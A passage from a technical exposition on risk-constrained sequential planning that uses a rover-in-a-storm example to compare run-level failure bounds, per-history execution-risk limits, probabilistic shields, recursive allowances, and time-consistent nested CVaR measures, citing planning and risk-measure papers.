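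The weather works like a draw between the camps, but an uneven one. The driver who lost the lots could not complain, because both drivers had the same chance. People in the southern camp can reply that their chance of an accident was always more than four times as high as the other camp's. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that debates over dynamic inconsistency have mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, although similar considerations apply to a preference for fairness. So someone who values even chances may also prefer one arrangement before the weather is known and another afterwards.

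### How well anyone knows the rare branch

The plan's 4.9% risk depends heavily on the storm's probability. Each additional percentage point adds 0.39 points to the prior risk, so the plan breaks the 5% bound if storms come in more than about 10.3% of runs. If they come in 20% of runs, the prior risk is 8.8%. Taking the careful route in both kinds of weather has a risk of 1% however often storms come.

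Records are rarely enough to settle such a small difference. If 10 of 100 comparable days on record had storms, the estimated storm probability has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A true probability of 13% would be quite compatible with these data, and the plan's total risk would then be about 6.1%.

The route's risk in the storm is harder still to estimate, because there are few storms to learn from. Suppose the true risk is 45%, which would bring the total to 5.4%. The operators test the fast route in ten storms and approve it if they lose no more than four rovers, an observed risk of 40% or less. They would approve it about half the time. Using an optimiser to choose among many routes on such evidence makes the problem worse, because it tends to pick routes whose risk the trials underestimated.

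A limit on total failure probability permits the highest conditional risk in the rarest branches, where there is usually the least evidence. An operator who doesn't trust the storm data therefore has a reason to cap the risk in the storm branch, apart from any concern about consistency or fairness. She might still accept a 40% risk in a branch she had observed a thousand times.

### Whether someone will be able to replan

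A plan that depends on a dangerous action in the storm should account for what the operators will do there. Suppose they overrule the fast route in a fraction q of storms. With the spare battery on board, each overruled storm run has a reward of 1.7 instead of 9.7, so the average reward is 9.7 − 0.8q. Without the battery, taking the careful route in all weather gives an average reward of 9.2. Loading the battery therefore gives a higher average reward only if the operators overrule the plan in fewer than 62.5% of storms.

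The opposite case is a storm that cuts the radio link. Nobody can then intervene in the branch where the rover takes its greatest risk, so the operators must settle any doubts about the 40% before departure. It would be a mistake to accept the plan on the assumption that someone will review it if things go badly.

Where replanning is possible, the organisation has to decide whose judgement prevails. Strotz faces the same question about which of a person's successive selves has the right to decide. He describes the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and thinks consumer sovereignty has no meaning in this setting. He suggests trusting people's choices about periods that don't begin for a couple of years, because nothing is close enough to distort their view. He makes this suggestion only for a world without risk and uncertainty.

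For the rover, this supports choosing the storm limit before departure, when no storm is alarming or tempting the operators. It doesn't support holding them to the plan if they learn something the model left out. They can separate the two cases by requiring a reason for each change to the plan. New information about the route counts as a reason, but the storm's arrival doesn't, because the plan already provided for it.

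### One run or many

If the operators send out a thousand rovers, each with its own weather, they should expect to lose 49, about 9 in clear weather and 40 in storms. The actual number would usually be between about 35 and 63. They can plan for losses on that scale, and the fast route reliably raises the average reward. The high risk in storms matters to them mainly because it adds to the total losses.

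Having many rovers doesn't make the total loss predictable if they all depend on the same weather. Suppose all thousand leave on the same day. With probability 0.9 the sky is clear and about 10 are lost, and with probability 0.1 a storm arrives and about 400 are lost. The expected loss is still 49, but the actual loss will be far from that in either case. A fleet that can't survive losing 400 rovers needs a limit on the risk in a storm, even though each rover's overall failure probability meets the bound.

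The operators of a single mission can't rely on such an average, because they will see one kind of weather and keep or lose one rover. The total failure probability of 4.9% is still a sound basis for comparing plans before departure, and someone who maximises expected reward would choose the same plan for one run as for a thousand. But the gain of 0.8 in average reward comes from earning 8 more in one run out of ten, and in that run the chance of losing the only rover is 40%. If losing it would end the programme, the loss from a failure is greater than the value of the vehicle, and the operators should compare that greater loss with the 20.5 units above.

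## Limiting the remaining risk at every decision point

The operators can rule out a 40% risk in the storm by limiting execution risk itself. A per-history limit requires

ER(h) ≤ θ

after every history h that the policy can reach without having failed. With a threshold θ of 5%, this includes the run-level bound, because the start of the run is one of those histories. The limit applies again once the rover has observed the weather, so a low risk in clear weather no longer earns the storm a larger allowance.

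### The price of the limit

With fixed routes, a 5% limit allows only the careful route in both kinds of weather, which earns 9.2 instead of 10.0. That policy's total risk is 1%, so part of the loss arises because the rover can't use all the risk the limit allows.

Randomised policies remove that part. The mixture with a 5% risk in each kind of weather earns 9.64, and the best policy under the run-level bound alone earns 10.01 at the same prior risk, so spreading the risk evenly lowers the earnings by 0.37. The operators can reduce this loss by keeping the 5% run-level bound and adding a looser cap on the risk in each kind of weather.

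| Cap in each kind of weather | Risk in clear weather | Risk in a storm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.64 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 10% | 9.69 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 20% | 9.80 |
| 40% | 1.1% | 40% | 10.01 |

Lowering the cap by one percentage point reduces the reward by about 0.01 units, so halving the storm risk from 40% to 20% reduces it by about 0.21, or 2% of the total. With fixed routes, the reward changes in jumps. Any cap from 5% to just under 40% gives 9.2, because the rover has no route with a risk between those values. If it also had the medium route through the storm, with a reward of 6 and a risk of 10%, a cap of 10% would give 9.6.

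For the randomised policies, the storm risk is calculated before the rover draws its route at random. Under the 5% cap, about one in ten rovers in a storm draws the fast route and then faces a 40% risk. If the modeller counts the result of the draw as part of the history, the limit excludes these policies too.

### When no policy can meet a single number

After a breakdown in the shadow, even the best continuation fails 30% of the time, so no action meets a 5% limit on the remaining risk. The limit applies to every history that the policy can reach, so the planner must keep the rover out of the shadow altogether, even though such breakdowns would add only 3 percentage points to the prior risk. If the same breakdown could happen on every route, no policy would meet the limit.

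The operators could set a different threshold for each kind of state, such as 5% for a working rover and 35% for one that has broken down. The planner would then have a permitted action after the breakdown, and it would also be allowed to enter the shadow as long as the risk before entry stays within 5%. However, somebody has to choose and defend a threshold for every kind of state.

Another solution is to limit avoidable risk. The rule becomes

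ER(h) ≤ L(h) + m,

where L(h) is the lowest achievable risk and m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 4 points, the limit is 5% in clear weather, 5% in the storm and 34% after the breakdown. Some policy always meets this rule, because the policy with the lowest risk does. The prior risk can't exceed L(s₀) + m, which is 5% for the rover.

Engineers use similar rules in shields, which block an agent's riskier actions before it can take them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its shield for a threshold that some action can always meet. Where no action meets it, the shield allows the action that comes closest and any other within a set margin of that one. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks a fixed number of steps ahead and has a similar fallback, with the margin measured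 from the safest action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) always compares each action with the safest one. It explains that a fixed threshold is a problem because, over an unlimited run, the probability of an eventual violation is often one.

These shields evaluate each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. The agent may use its margin again at the next decision, so the margins add up. An action's excess risk is the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable risk. A policy's prior risk is L(s₀) plus the expected sum of its actions' excess risks during the run. For the policy that takes the fast route in storms, this gives 1% + 0.1 × 39% = 4.9%, as before. An agent that accepts one percentage point of excess risk at each of ten decisions can end up almost ten points above the lowest achievable risk. The rule with the margin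 m avoids this because it counts the risk of the policy's actual later actions.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example with a 10% bound in which a shield permits each of two actions, but a policy that takes both exceeds the bound. The paper also proves that no shield can guarantee such a bound without interfering with at least one agent that already meets it. If the rover's run-level bound is 6%, for example, an agent that takes the fast route only in storms meets it with a risk of 4.9%, and one that takes it only in clear weather meets it with a risk of 5.5%. A shield that interferes with neither agent must allow the fast route in both kinds of weather, so it also allows an agent that always takes the fast route, which has a risk of 9.4%.

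### An allowance that shrinks along each history

For planners that can't observe the state directly, Ho and colleagues define the recursively constrained POMDP. An ordinary constrained POMDP limits the expected cost from the start, and they add a limit after every history the policy can reach. Let K be the limit on total expected cost and γ the discount factor. Let W(h) be the expected cost of the actions already taken along the history h, and V(h) the expected cost from now on. After t steps, the policy must satisfy

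W(h) + γᵗ V(h) ≤ K.

The planner doesn't need to store W. It can carry an allowance d, which starts at K and changes after each action a:

d(h′) = (d(h) − C(h, a)) / γ,

where C(h, a) is the expected cost of that action given the history. The condition then becomes V(h) ≤ d(h).

In the cave example, the rover has incurred no cost when its sensor reports rocks, so its allowance is still 5. Driving through has an expected cost of 8, which exceeds the allowance and rules out the plan that a constrained POMDP selects. The chance that the sensor would have reported no rocks makes no difference. The 41% residual budget, by contrast, depends on the route in clear weather, and Shapiro objected to this dependence.

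Planning on the pair of belief and allowance restores Bellman's principle. Like a residual budget, the allowance has to be part of the state, but past actions fix the allowance, whereas the planner chooses how to divide a residual budget among later branches.

Ho and colleagues also prove that if any policy meets these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose a policy tosses a coin between two actions. The next history includes the action that came up, so the policy must stay within the limits after either result. Since both actions are acceptable, always taking the one with the higher reward is at least as good. This argument fails under a run-level bound, because a risky action may be acceptable only when the policy mixes it with a safe one. For the rover, the recursive limit therefore excludes the mixture that earns 9.64 and leaves the careful route, which earns 9.2.

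Such a limit still allows costs from bad luck. A rover that drives in after a report of no rocks will hit rocks 20% of the time, but its plan is acceptable because the expected cost was only 2. Ho and colleagues consider a worst-case limit, which would allow no violation in any run, too conservative when the state is uncertain.

### The search algorithm and its benchmarks

Their algorithm, ARCS, first computes a cautious policy that approximately minimises cost. It then grows a tree of histories and stores a belief, an allowance, and upper and lower estimates of reward and cost at each node. It assumes that the agent will follow the cautious policy from the edge of the tree onwards. In each round it extends the tree, updates the estimates from the leaves back to the root, and removes branches that can't be part of the best acceptable policy. It removes a branch if even the lower estimate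 of its cost exceeds the allowance, or if an acceptable alternative is certain to earn more reward.

The limits apply at every future step, but the tree is finite, so the algorithm also needs a guarantee for the steps beyond its leaves. It uses C, the highest cost the cautious policy can incur in a single step. If C/(1 − γ) is within the allowance, the cautious policy stays acceptable forever. With C = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this requires an allowance of 2, and an allowance of 1 would guarantee only 13 steps. ARCS stops when the guarantee covers all future steps and the gap between the reward estimates at the root is small enough. Any answer it returns is sound, but on some problems it may never stop.

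By 2024, Ho and colleagues had compared ARCS with CGCP, a 2018 planner that limits only the expected cost from the start. They also tested a version of CGCP that updates the belief and the allowance at every step and then solves again. The test problems included the cave example, a larger tunnel map, a constrained form of the "tiger" problem, and three sizes of RockSample, in which a rover with a noisy sensor looks for valuable rocks on a grid.

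| Problem | CGCP: trials over the limit | CGCP: reward | Re-solving CGCP: trials over the limit | Re-solving CGCP: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
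| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

ARCS exceeded the limit in no trial. These percentages are the share of trials in which the allowance became negative, not the share in which something went wrong. In the cave, a rover that drives in after a report of rocks counts as a violation even if the tunnel is clear, while a rover that hits rocks after a report of none does not. The average cost reveals little about these violations. In the smallest RockSample problem, CGCP's average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 1, yet half of its trials exceeded the limit.

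The reward that ARCS gives up ranges from almost nothing in RockSample (5,7) to about 40% in RockSample (7,8). The limit may not explain all of the larger loss, because ARCS also searches more slowly. With the limit raised to 1,000, which is too high to have any effect, ARCS guaranteed a reward of only 15.3 in RockSample (5,7) after 1,000 seconds, while CGCP guaranteed 24.0. That gap comes from slower search. ARCS treats the same belief with two different allowances as two separate cases, so it can't reuse work as the other planners do.

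Solving again usually lowered CGCP's reward and didn't reliably keep it within the limit. In the cave, the rover set out for the tunnel on a plan worth 12 and turned back after a report of rocks. It earned 6.12 on average, but could have earned 10 by going round from the start. Violations remain because each new solution still limits only an average over what may happen next. In the smallest RockSample problem, solving again raised the share of violations from 51% to 78%.

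A violation rate of zero means little without the reward. Another planner in the same tests, CPBVI, had no violations in the two larger RockSample problems because it found no useful actions to take, and its reward was zero.

Later planners have applied limits after each history to larger problems. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, enforce a probabilistic constraint at every belief in the search tree, and their method works with continuous states, actions and observations, whereas ARCS needs finite sets. They object that a planner which applies its constraint only at the root ignores the fact that it will apply the constraint again at the next planning session, so the future it plans for differs from the robot's actual behaviour. They also found that tree search estimates the value of an action by averaging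 over all the later actions it has tried, including unsafe ones that the robot will never take. Their algorithm removes the unsafe actions and then corrects the averages. If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far.

Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, replace the single penalty on cost with penalties that depend on the history. They report better exploration and safer outcomes on a toy example and two large problems. Separate penalties would also be useful for the rover. Keeping it off the fast route takes a penalty above 20.5 per failure in the storm but only above 10 in clear weather, so a single penalty high enough for the storm is about twice as high as necessary in clear weather.

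### How much allowance a survivor keeps

The recursion for the allowance depends on when the modeller counts failure, although both common choices give the same prior risk. One choice counts each action's probability of immediate failure, so a leg with a 3% risk adds 0.03 to the total whether or not the rover survives it. The other counts 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, so the total for a surviving rover is still 0. With a 5% limit and no discounting, the allowances differ as follows.

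| Rule | Allowance after surviving a 3% leg | Allowance after surviving five 1% steps |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the risk of each action | 2% | 0 |
| Charge 1 on entering failure | 5% | 5% |
| Residual budget for all survivors | 2.06% | 0.10% |

Deducting risk for each action is slightly stricter than the residual budget, because it doesn't correct for the rovers that have already failed. It suits operators who think, like Machina, that a risk someone has run without harm can still count. Deducting only on failure reduces the recursion to the limit ER(h) ≤ 5%, which ignores past risk. Both rules keep the limit at 5% in the storm, since observing the weather carries no risk.

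When the rover can't see whether it has failed, the charge for failure is the probability that it has failed. In the forbidden zone example, this charge is about 0.58 for a rover that receives a warning, which exceeds a 40% limit. The execution risk at the same point is about 30%, which is within the limit.

If a planner solves the problem again after a leg with a 3% failure risk and applies only the plain 5% limit, it resets the budget, and the total risk can again reach 7.85%. The original plan still meets that limit, but it may no longer be optimal. If the planner instead carries forward the smaller allowance of 2%, the total is at most 3% + 0.97 × 2%, or 4.94%.

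### A threshold for each state

Gan and Mandal give every state s a threshold θ(s). In a subprocess-constrained Markov decision process, the expected discounted cost from any reachable history onward must not exceed the threshold of the state where that history ends. They want every continuation to meet the same requirements as a process starting in that state.

When every state has its own limit, the best policy may have to remember how it reached the current state. In one example, the system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3. One action in state 3 has reward 0 and cost 0, and the other has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on remaining cost is 0 at state 1 and 1 at states 2 and 3. A stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, must act the same way in state 3 wherever the run began. Any chance of taking the action with reward 1 would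 break the limit at state 1, so every acceptable stationary policy earns zero. A policy that remembers the starting state can take that action only after state 2, and it earns γ/2.

This example is also time-inconsistent. A planner that solves the problem again in state 3 using only that state's threshold will take the profitable action, even if the run began in state 1. The operators have to carry the stricter earlier limit forward along with the state.

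Finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, including when the planner may exceed each limit by a small amount. Gan and Mandal prove this using logical formulas whose clauses can each be satisfied in three ways, each of which sets one variable to true or false. They build a decision process with one state per variable, which runs can enter from many different clauses. A stationary policy must act the same way in that state whichever clause the run came from, so choosing a good policy amounts to giving each variable one truth value so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied.

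Policies with memory are easier to compute. For each state, value-set iteration computes every pair of expected reward and expected cost that an acceptable policy could achieve from there. It starts with a set large enough to contain every possible pair. In each round, it keeps only the pairs whose cost is within the threshold and that some choice of action can produce from the pairs remaining at the next states. The sets shrink until they contain exactly the achievable pairs.

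To run the policy, the agent starts with the highest-reward pair as its target. At each step, it finds action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state that together produce the current target. It only has to store the current target, however long the run is.

The practical version rounds the sets to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision. Its policy earns within ε of the best acceptable reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. The running time can still be long because the grid can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and both tolerances at 0.01, the formula gives a grid spacing of 0.00005, while rewards and costs can reach 100 in either direction, so each state has about 16 trillion grid points. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of kinds of cost. Gan and Mandal's code avoids checking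 every point by searching only for the corners of each set. Their demonstration, with 4 states and 5 actions, converged after 37 rounds.

These guarantees assume a discount factor below 1, so they do not exactly limit the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps ahead counts as only 0.37 of a failure. Suppose a rover has a 0.05% risk of failure at every step. Its expected discounted cost is about 4.8% after every history, which meets a 5% threshold, but its probability of failing within 1,000 steps is about 39%. In the recursion of Ho and colleagues, discounting also makes the risk allowance grow. After 100 steps without cost, a 5% allowance has grown to 13.7%, and the rover may take that much risk in the next step. For runs of fixed length, a planner can avoid both effects by not discounting the cost of failure.

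### A test for each path

Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, applies a limit to each complete path, based on the odds of failure along it. It is meant to make very large problems solvable. Because the planner can check each path separately, it can use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising actions by random sampling. When a sampled path breaks the limit, Vulcan deletes the last action on it and continues the search without that action. If no actions remain at some point, it deletes the action that led there.

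In the 2018 experiments, Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space. It took three minutes to plan for a problem with about 35 trillion states. If the search stops early, Vulcan checks the immediate outcomes that its chosen policy could meet and that it has not yet sampled. The guarantee then covers only the explored part of the run.

If the limit on the odds is a constant Δ, the path test also caps the risk of every branch. Removing the early steps of a path cannot raise its odds of failure, so the rest of the path meets the limit too. The execution risk after any history is the average of the odds over the paths that continue from it, so it is at most Δ. So for the rover, a 5% limit on the odds of every path also limits the risk in the storm to 5%. The test is stricter than the per-history limit, since a route with a single 4.9% risk meets that limit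 but fails the test, because its odds of failure are 5.2%.

The path test doesn't make the risk equal, because one branch can use its whole allowance while another has almost no risk. The cap also differs between paths if it rises with reward, as Ayton and Williams allow. If each path may have failure odds of 0.5% per unit of expected reward, a path worth 10 has an odds limit of 5%, while a path to a rare mineral find worth 20 has an odds limit of 10%, or a failure probability of about 9%. The algorithm guarantees only that the total failure probability stays within the limit for the policy's average reward.

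Ayton and Williams measure a path's reward using the average reward of each action along it, which is the same whether the outcome is lucky or not. If the planner used the reward the path actually collects, one unlikely outcome with a poor reward could disqualify a good action.

### Violations that can recur

In *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013) object that conditional limits are needlessly conservative for systems that can violate a constraint and recover. Their example is a heated building, where comfort rules allow the room to leave its temperature band by a set amount each year. The usual controller limits the expected violation at the next step, given the state the system has reached. Korda and colleagues call this "far more conservative" than limiting the expected violation at each step over all possible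 runs.

Their controller records past violations. While the average so far is below the permitted level, it loosens the limit on the next step, and when the average is too high, it tightens the limit until the average comes back down. Suppose a room is allowed to be too cold in 10% of half-hour periods. If it has been too cold in 2 of the first 40, the controller can accept even a certain violation in the next period, because the average would then be 3 out of 41, or 7.3%. If it has been too cold in 4 of the 40, the risk in the next period must be at most 10%. A separate hard limit on the size of each violation always applies.

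In 100 simulations of 50 hours each, this controller used between 8.8% and 20% less energy than one that never allowed a violation. Korda and colleagues did not test a controller with conditional limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this saving such a controller would have missed.

The argument depends on good periods making up for bad ones within a single run. Warm half-hours in the afternoon can offset cold ones in the morning because the same people experience both. Nothing later in the run can make up for losing a rover in the storm, so low risk elsewhere can only help other rovers or other possible runs.

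Averaging isn't always justified, however, even when violations recur. Gan and Mandal give the example of an online service with an error budget, an allowance for slow or failed requests. They consider it unacceptable for the service to enter a congested state where too many failures are expected from then on, even if the average expected at the start was within the budget. The users who arrive during the congestion may not be the ones who had fast service before it.

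## Replacing the failure probability with a stricter measure of risk

A per-history limit applies the same measure, the failure probability, at more points in the run. Banks and some engineers have instead changed the measure, because the probability of failure doesn't reflect how bad the failures are.

### From a quantile to the mean of the worst outcomes

Suppose that each run ends with a cost and that any cost above zero counts as a failure. Limiting the failure probability to 5% then means that, if one sorts the runs from cheapest to most expensive, the cost at the 95% mark must be zero or less. Financial analysts call the cost at such a mark the value at risk, or VaR. For a cost Z and a share α of runs allowed beyond the mark,

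VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 exactly when P(Z > 0) ≤ α.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, show how this can mislead a planner that minimises VaR. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. With α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the planner chooses the second despite its 0.2 probability of costing ten billion.

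Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called average value at risk or tail value at risk, is the mean cost of the worst share α of outcomes. For the first controller, the worst 30% consists of the 20% of runs that cost 3 and 10% that cost 2, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3 = 2.67. For the second controller, it is about 6.7 billion. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

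CVaR is also better than VaR for combining risks, because the CVaR of a sum of losses is never more than the sum of their CVaRs. VaR can violate this rule. For example, two independent drives that each have a 4% chance of losing a rover both have a VaR of zero at the 5% level, but together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is one rover.

If failure is all or nothing, however, CVaR adds no information. If the penalty is 1 for losing the rover and 0 otherwise, and the failure probability is p, then the CVaR is p/α, capped at 1. Requiring the CVaR of the worst 10% to be at most 0.5 is therefore the same as requiring p to be at most 5%, and the planner still takes the fast route in the storm. Majumdar and Pavone accept that probability limits are suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. CVaR makes a difference when failures vary in severity, as when the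 rover might lose a wheel, an instrument or everything.

### One judgement for the whole run

A planner that applies such a measure once, to the total cost of the run, can contradict itself later. For example, the limit on variance described earlier leads the planner to waste 10 just to keep the total constant. Chow and Pavone describe such a planner as seeking to incur losses.

Variance has a more basic fault that appears even without a second stage. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, but a planner that minimises the mean plus the variance picks the second, because the sum is 3.44 for the second and 3.75 for the first.

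That mistake can't happen with CVaR, because a plan with a higher cost in every situation always has at least as high a CVaR. But CVaR can still be inconsistent over time. In an example from Chow and Pavone, a plan is acceptable if the mean cost of its worst two-thirds of outcomes is not positive. The plan fails this test at the start, although it passes in every state that can follow.

In an invented example of this, a run reaches one of two equally likely states. Each state has three equally likely costs, with gains written as negative costs.

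| Point of assessment | Possible costs | Worst two-thirds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 10, −10, −20 | 10, −10 | 0 |
| Second state | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Start | all six | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 |

At the start, the worst two-thirds of the whole run's outcomes include one of the three outcomes from the first state and all three from the second. Once the run has reached the first state, the worst two-thirds of the outcomes still possible include a gain of 10 that the assessment at the start left out.

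The contradiction can also go the other way. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with two steps that each go up or down. The run costs 100 if the steps differ and nothing if they match. The planner doesn't know whether the probability of going up is 0.4 or 0.6, and assumes whichever gives the higher expected cost. After the first step, whether it went up or down, that expected cost is 60, so the planner prefers a certain cost of 50. At the start, both probabilities give an expected cost of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48, so the planner prefers the run to a certain cost of 50.

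Such reversals can change a planner's choice of policy. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the mean reward over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.7 for one policy and 0 for another, so a planner looking ahead from the start prefers the first. If it evaluates the worst tenth again at a later state, it prefers the second. One remedy is to commit to the original choice, which requires raising the share of worst outcomes the planner averages over from 0.1 at the start to 1.0 at the later state. If a run has already landed in its unlucky tenth, all of its continuations belong to that tenth, so the planner should average over all of them. Like the residual budget, the new share depends on the plan made at the start.

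CVaR constraints can also be time-inconsistent. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) notes that a CVaR limit on a system's distance from a safe set can hold at the start but fail when evaluated with later information. The paper therefore limits the CVaR at each stage given everything known one step earlier.

### Applying the measure one stage at a time

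The usual repair is to work backward. At the last stage, the planner applies a risk measure to the cost of that stage alone. It adds the result to the cost of the stage before, applies the measure again, and continues to the start:

risk at stage k = Z_k + ρ( Z_{k+1} + ρ( Z_{k+2} + … + ρ( Z_N ) … ) ).

Here Z_k is the cost at stage k, and ρ is a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR, that covers only what may happen between one stage and the next. If ρ is the expected value, the formula gives the ordinary expected total cost.

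The nested measure is consistent over time. If two plans cost the same up to some later stage, and one is no riskier than the other in every state at that stage, then that plan is also no riskier now. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2013) derives this from a theorem of Ruszczyński, which covers any one-step measure that satisfies four conditions. One condition is that a plan that costs more in every case is never ranked as less risky. Ruszczyński also proved that, under weak assumptions, every consistent measure has this nested form. In the up-or-down example, the nested risk is 60 both at the start and after the first step, so the certain cost of 50 is better at both times.

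Majumdar and Pavone point out that nested measures of this type also meet Shapiro's requirement that a decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur. They recommend these measures for robots that make decisions in sequence.

A rover with a 1% risk of failure at every step shows what the nested number measures. Charge 1 for failure and take the worst 5% at each step. Let V be the nested value of the remaining steps for a rover that survives this one. The worst 5% consists of the 1% that fail now, with value 1, and a further 4% that survive, with value V. The nested value is therefore

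(0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × V) / 0.05 = 0.2 + 0.8V.

With no steps left, V is 0. Each extra step multiplies the gap between V and 1 by 0.8, so V with n steps left is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Steps | Failure probability | CVaR of the whole run, worst 5% | Nested CVaR, worst 5% at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The nested value equals the failure probability of a rover whose risk at each step is 20% instead of 1%. Over ten steps it is 0.89, although only 9.6% of runs fail at the actual risk of 1% per step. The CVaR of the whole run is even higher, at 1, because the worst 5% of runs all fail.

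When costs accumulate, applying CVaR at every step is much stricter than applying it once to the total. Suppose a rover has a 5% chance at each of ten steps of a fault that costs one day. The expected loss is half a day, and the mean loss in the worst 5% of runs is about 2.3 days. The worst 5% of outcomes at each step are all faults, so the nested CVaR is 10 days, the loss from a fault at every step, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Katsuki and Matsumoto (2014), in *Tail VaR Measures in a Multi-period Setting*, find that the usual strong form of time consistency makes this measure too severe for practical use in finance, and they propose a weaker form.

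### What nesting does to the storm

If we use the worst 5% of outcomes at each stage, the nested value is 1 for every policy that takes a fast route in either kind of weather. Using the worst half instead distinguishes the policies better.

| Route in clear weather | Route in a storm | Failure probability | CVaR of the whole run, worst half | Nested CVaR, worst half at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
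| Careful | Careful | 1% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Careful | Fast | 4.9% | 0.098 | 0.176 |
| Fast | Careful | 5.5% | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| Fast | Fast | 9.4% | 0.188 | 0.256 |

For the second row, the nested value is 0.40/0.5 = 0.8 for the storm and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for clear weather. The worst half of the weather consists of the storm, which has probability 0.1, and clear weather for the remaining 0.4. This gives (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.02)/0.5 = 0.176.

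The failure probability and the CVaR of the whole run both rank the fast route in a storm as slightly safer than the fast route in clear weather. The nested measure reverses this order because it gives extra weight first to the bad weather and then to the bad outcomes in that weather. With a nested limit of 0.15, the planner would drive fast in clear weather and carefully in the storm, and earn 9.65 instead of 10.0.

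A limit on a consistent measure can still be inconsistent. If the operators set the nested limit at 0.18, the plan with the fast route in the storm passes before departure, but it fails if they apply the same limit again in the storm, where its nested value is 0.8. The failure probability has the same problem. It is the expected value of a cost of 0 or 1, and expected values are consistent measures, but a 5% limit on it still leads to contradictions.

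Chow and Pavone's dynamic programme therefore carries a threshold along with the state, as the version for failure probabilities does, but it uses the one-step risk measure instead of the weighted average of later budgets. With thresholds of 0.8 in the storm and 0.02 in clear weather, the rover stays within the limit of 0.18 at the start and again drives fast in the storm, which only a fixed threshold at every history would prevent.

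Operators also lose a number they can check against experience. Someone who sends out a thousand rovers can check a 5% failure rate by counting the losses, but no count corresponds to a nested value of 0.12. Majumdar and Pavone suggest interpreting a risk measure as the deposit a regulator would demand to cover a robot's possible costs. A nested value would then be the deposit needed today to cover, at the chosen level, the deposit the regulator will demand tomorrow. They concede that nested measures are harder to interpret than a single measure of the total, and leave open whether this difficulty is avoidable.

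### A shortcut that can overstate the result

Planners who want the CVaR of the whole run, without nesting, need some other way to calculate it step by step. A popular method lets the share α change from branch to branch. For rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest, the formula is

CVaR_α = the minimum over w of Σ p(s′) w(s′) CVaR_{αw(s′)}(s′).

The weight w(s′) measures how over-represented the next state s′ is among the worst outcomes. The weights average 1, and none can exceed 1/α. The new share αw(s′) is the fraction of that state's outcomes that are among the worst share α of outcomes for the whole run. In the invented example with six costs, this share is one third for the first state and 1 for the second.

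In 2015, Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on this formula. It treats each pair of state and current share as one larger state and chooses an action for it. Many later methods used the algorithm, until Hau and colleagues published a counterexample in 2023. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why the algorithm can fail. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but the algorithm's policy changes its action when the share changes, so the algorithm may assess one action while the agent takes another.

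The counterexample uses the worst half of outcomes. The run moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, the policy takes action a₁ if the share of that state's runs counted in the worst half is above 0.5, and action a₂ otherwise. The algorithm keeps the share at 0.5, so the agent takes a₂. But then the worst half of all runs consists of exactly those that pass through state 1, so the correct share there is 1, and at that share the policy would take a₁. No value of the share is consistent with both the action the policy takes and the worst outcomes that result.

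An example with made-up rewards shows how large the error can be. State 2 gives a reward of 12. In state 1, the agent can choose a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 0 or 30 with equal probability.

- If it takes the certain 5, the worst half of runs are those in state 1, and the CVaR is 5.
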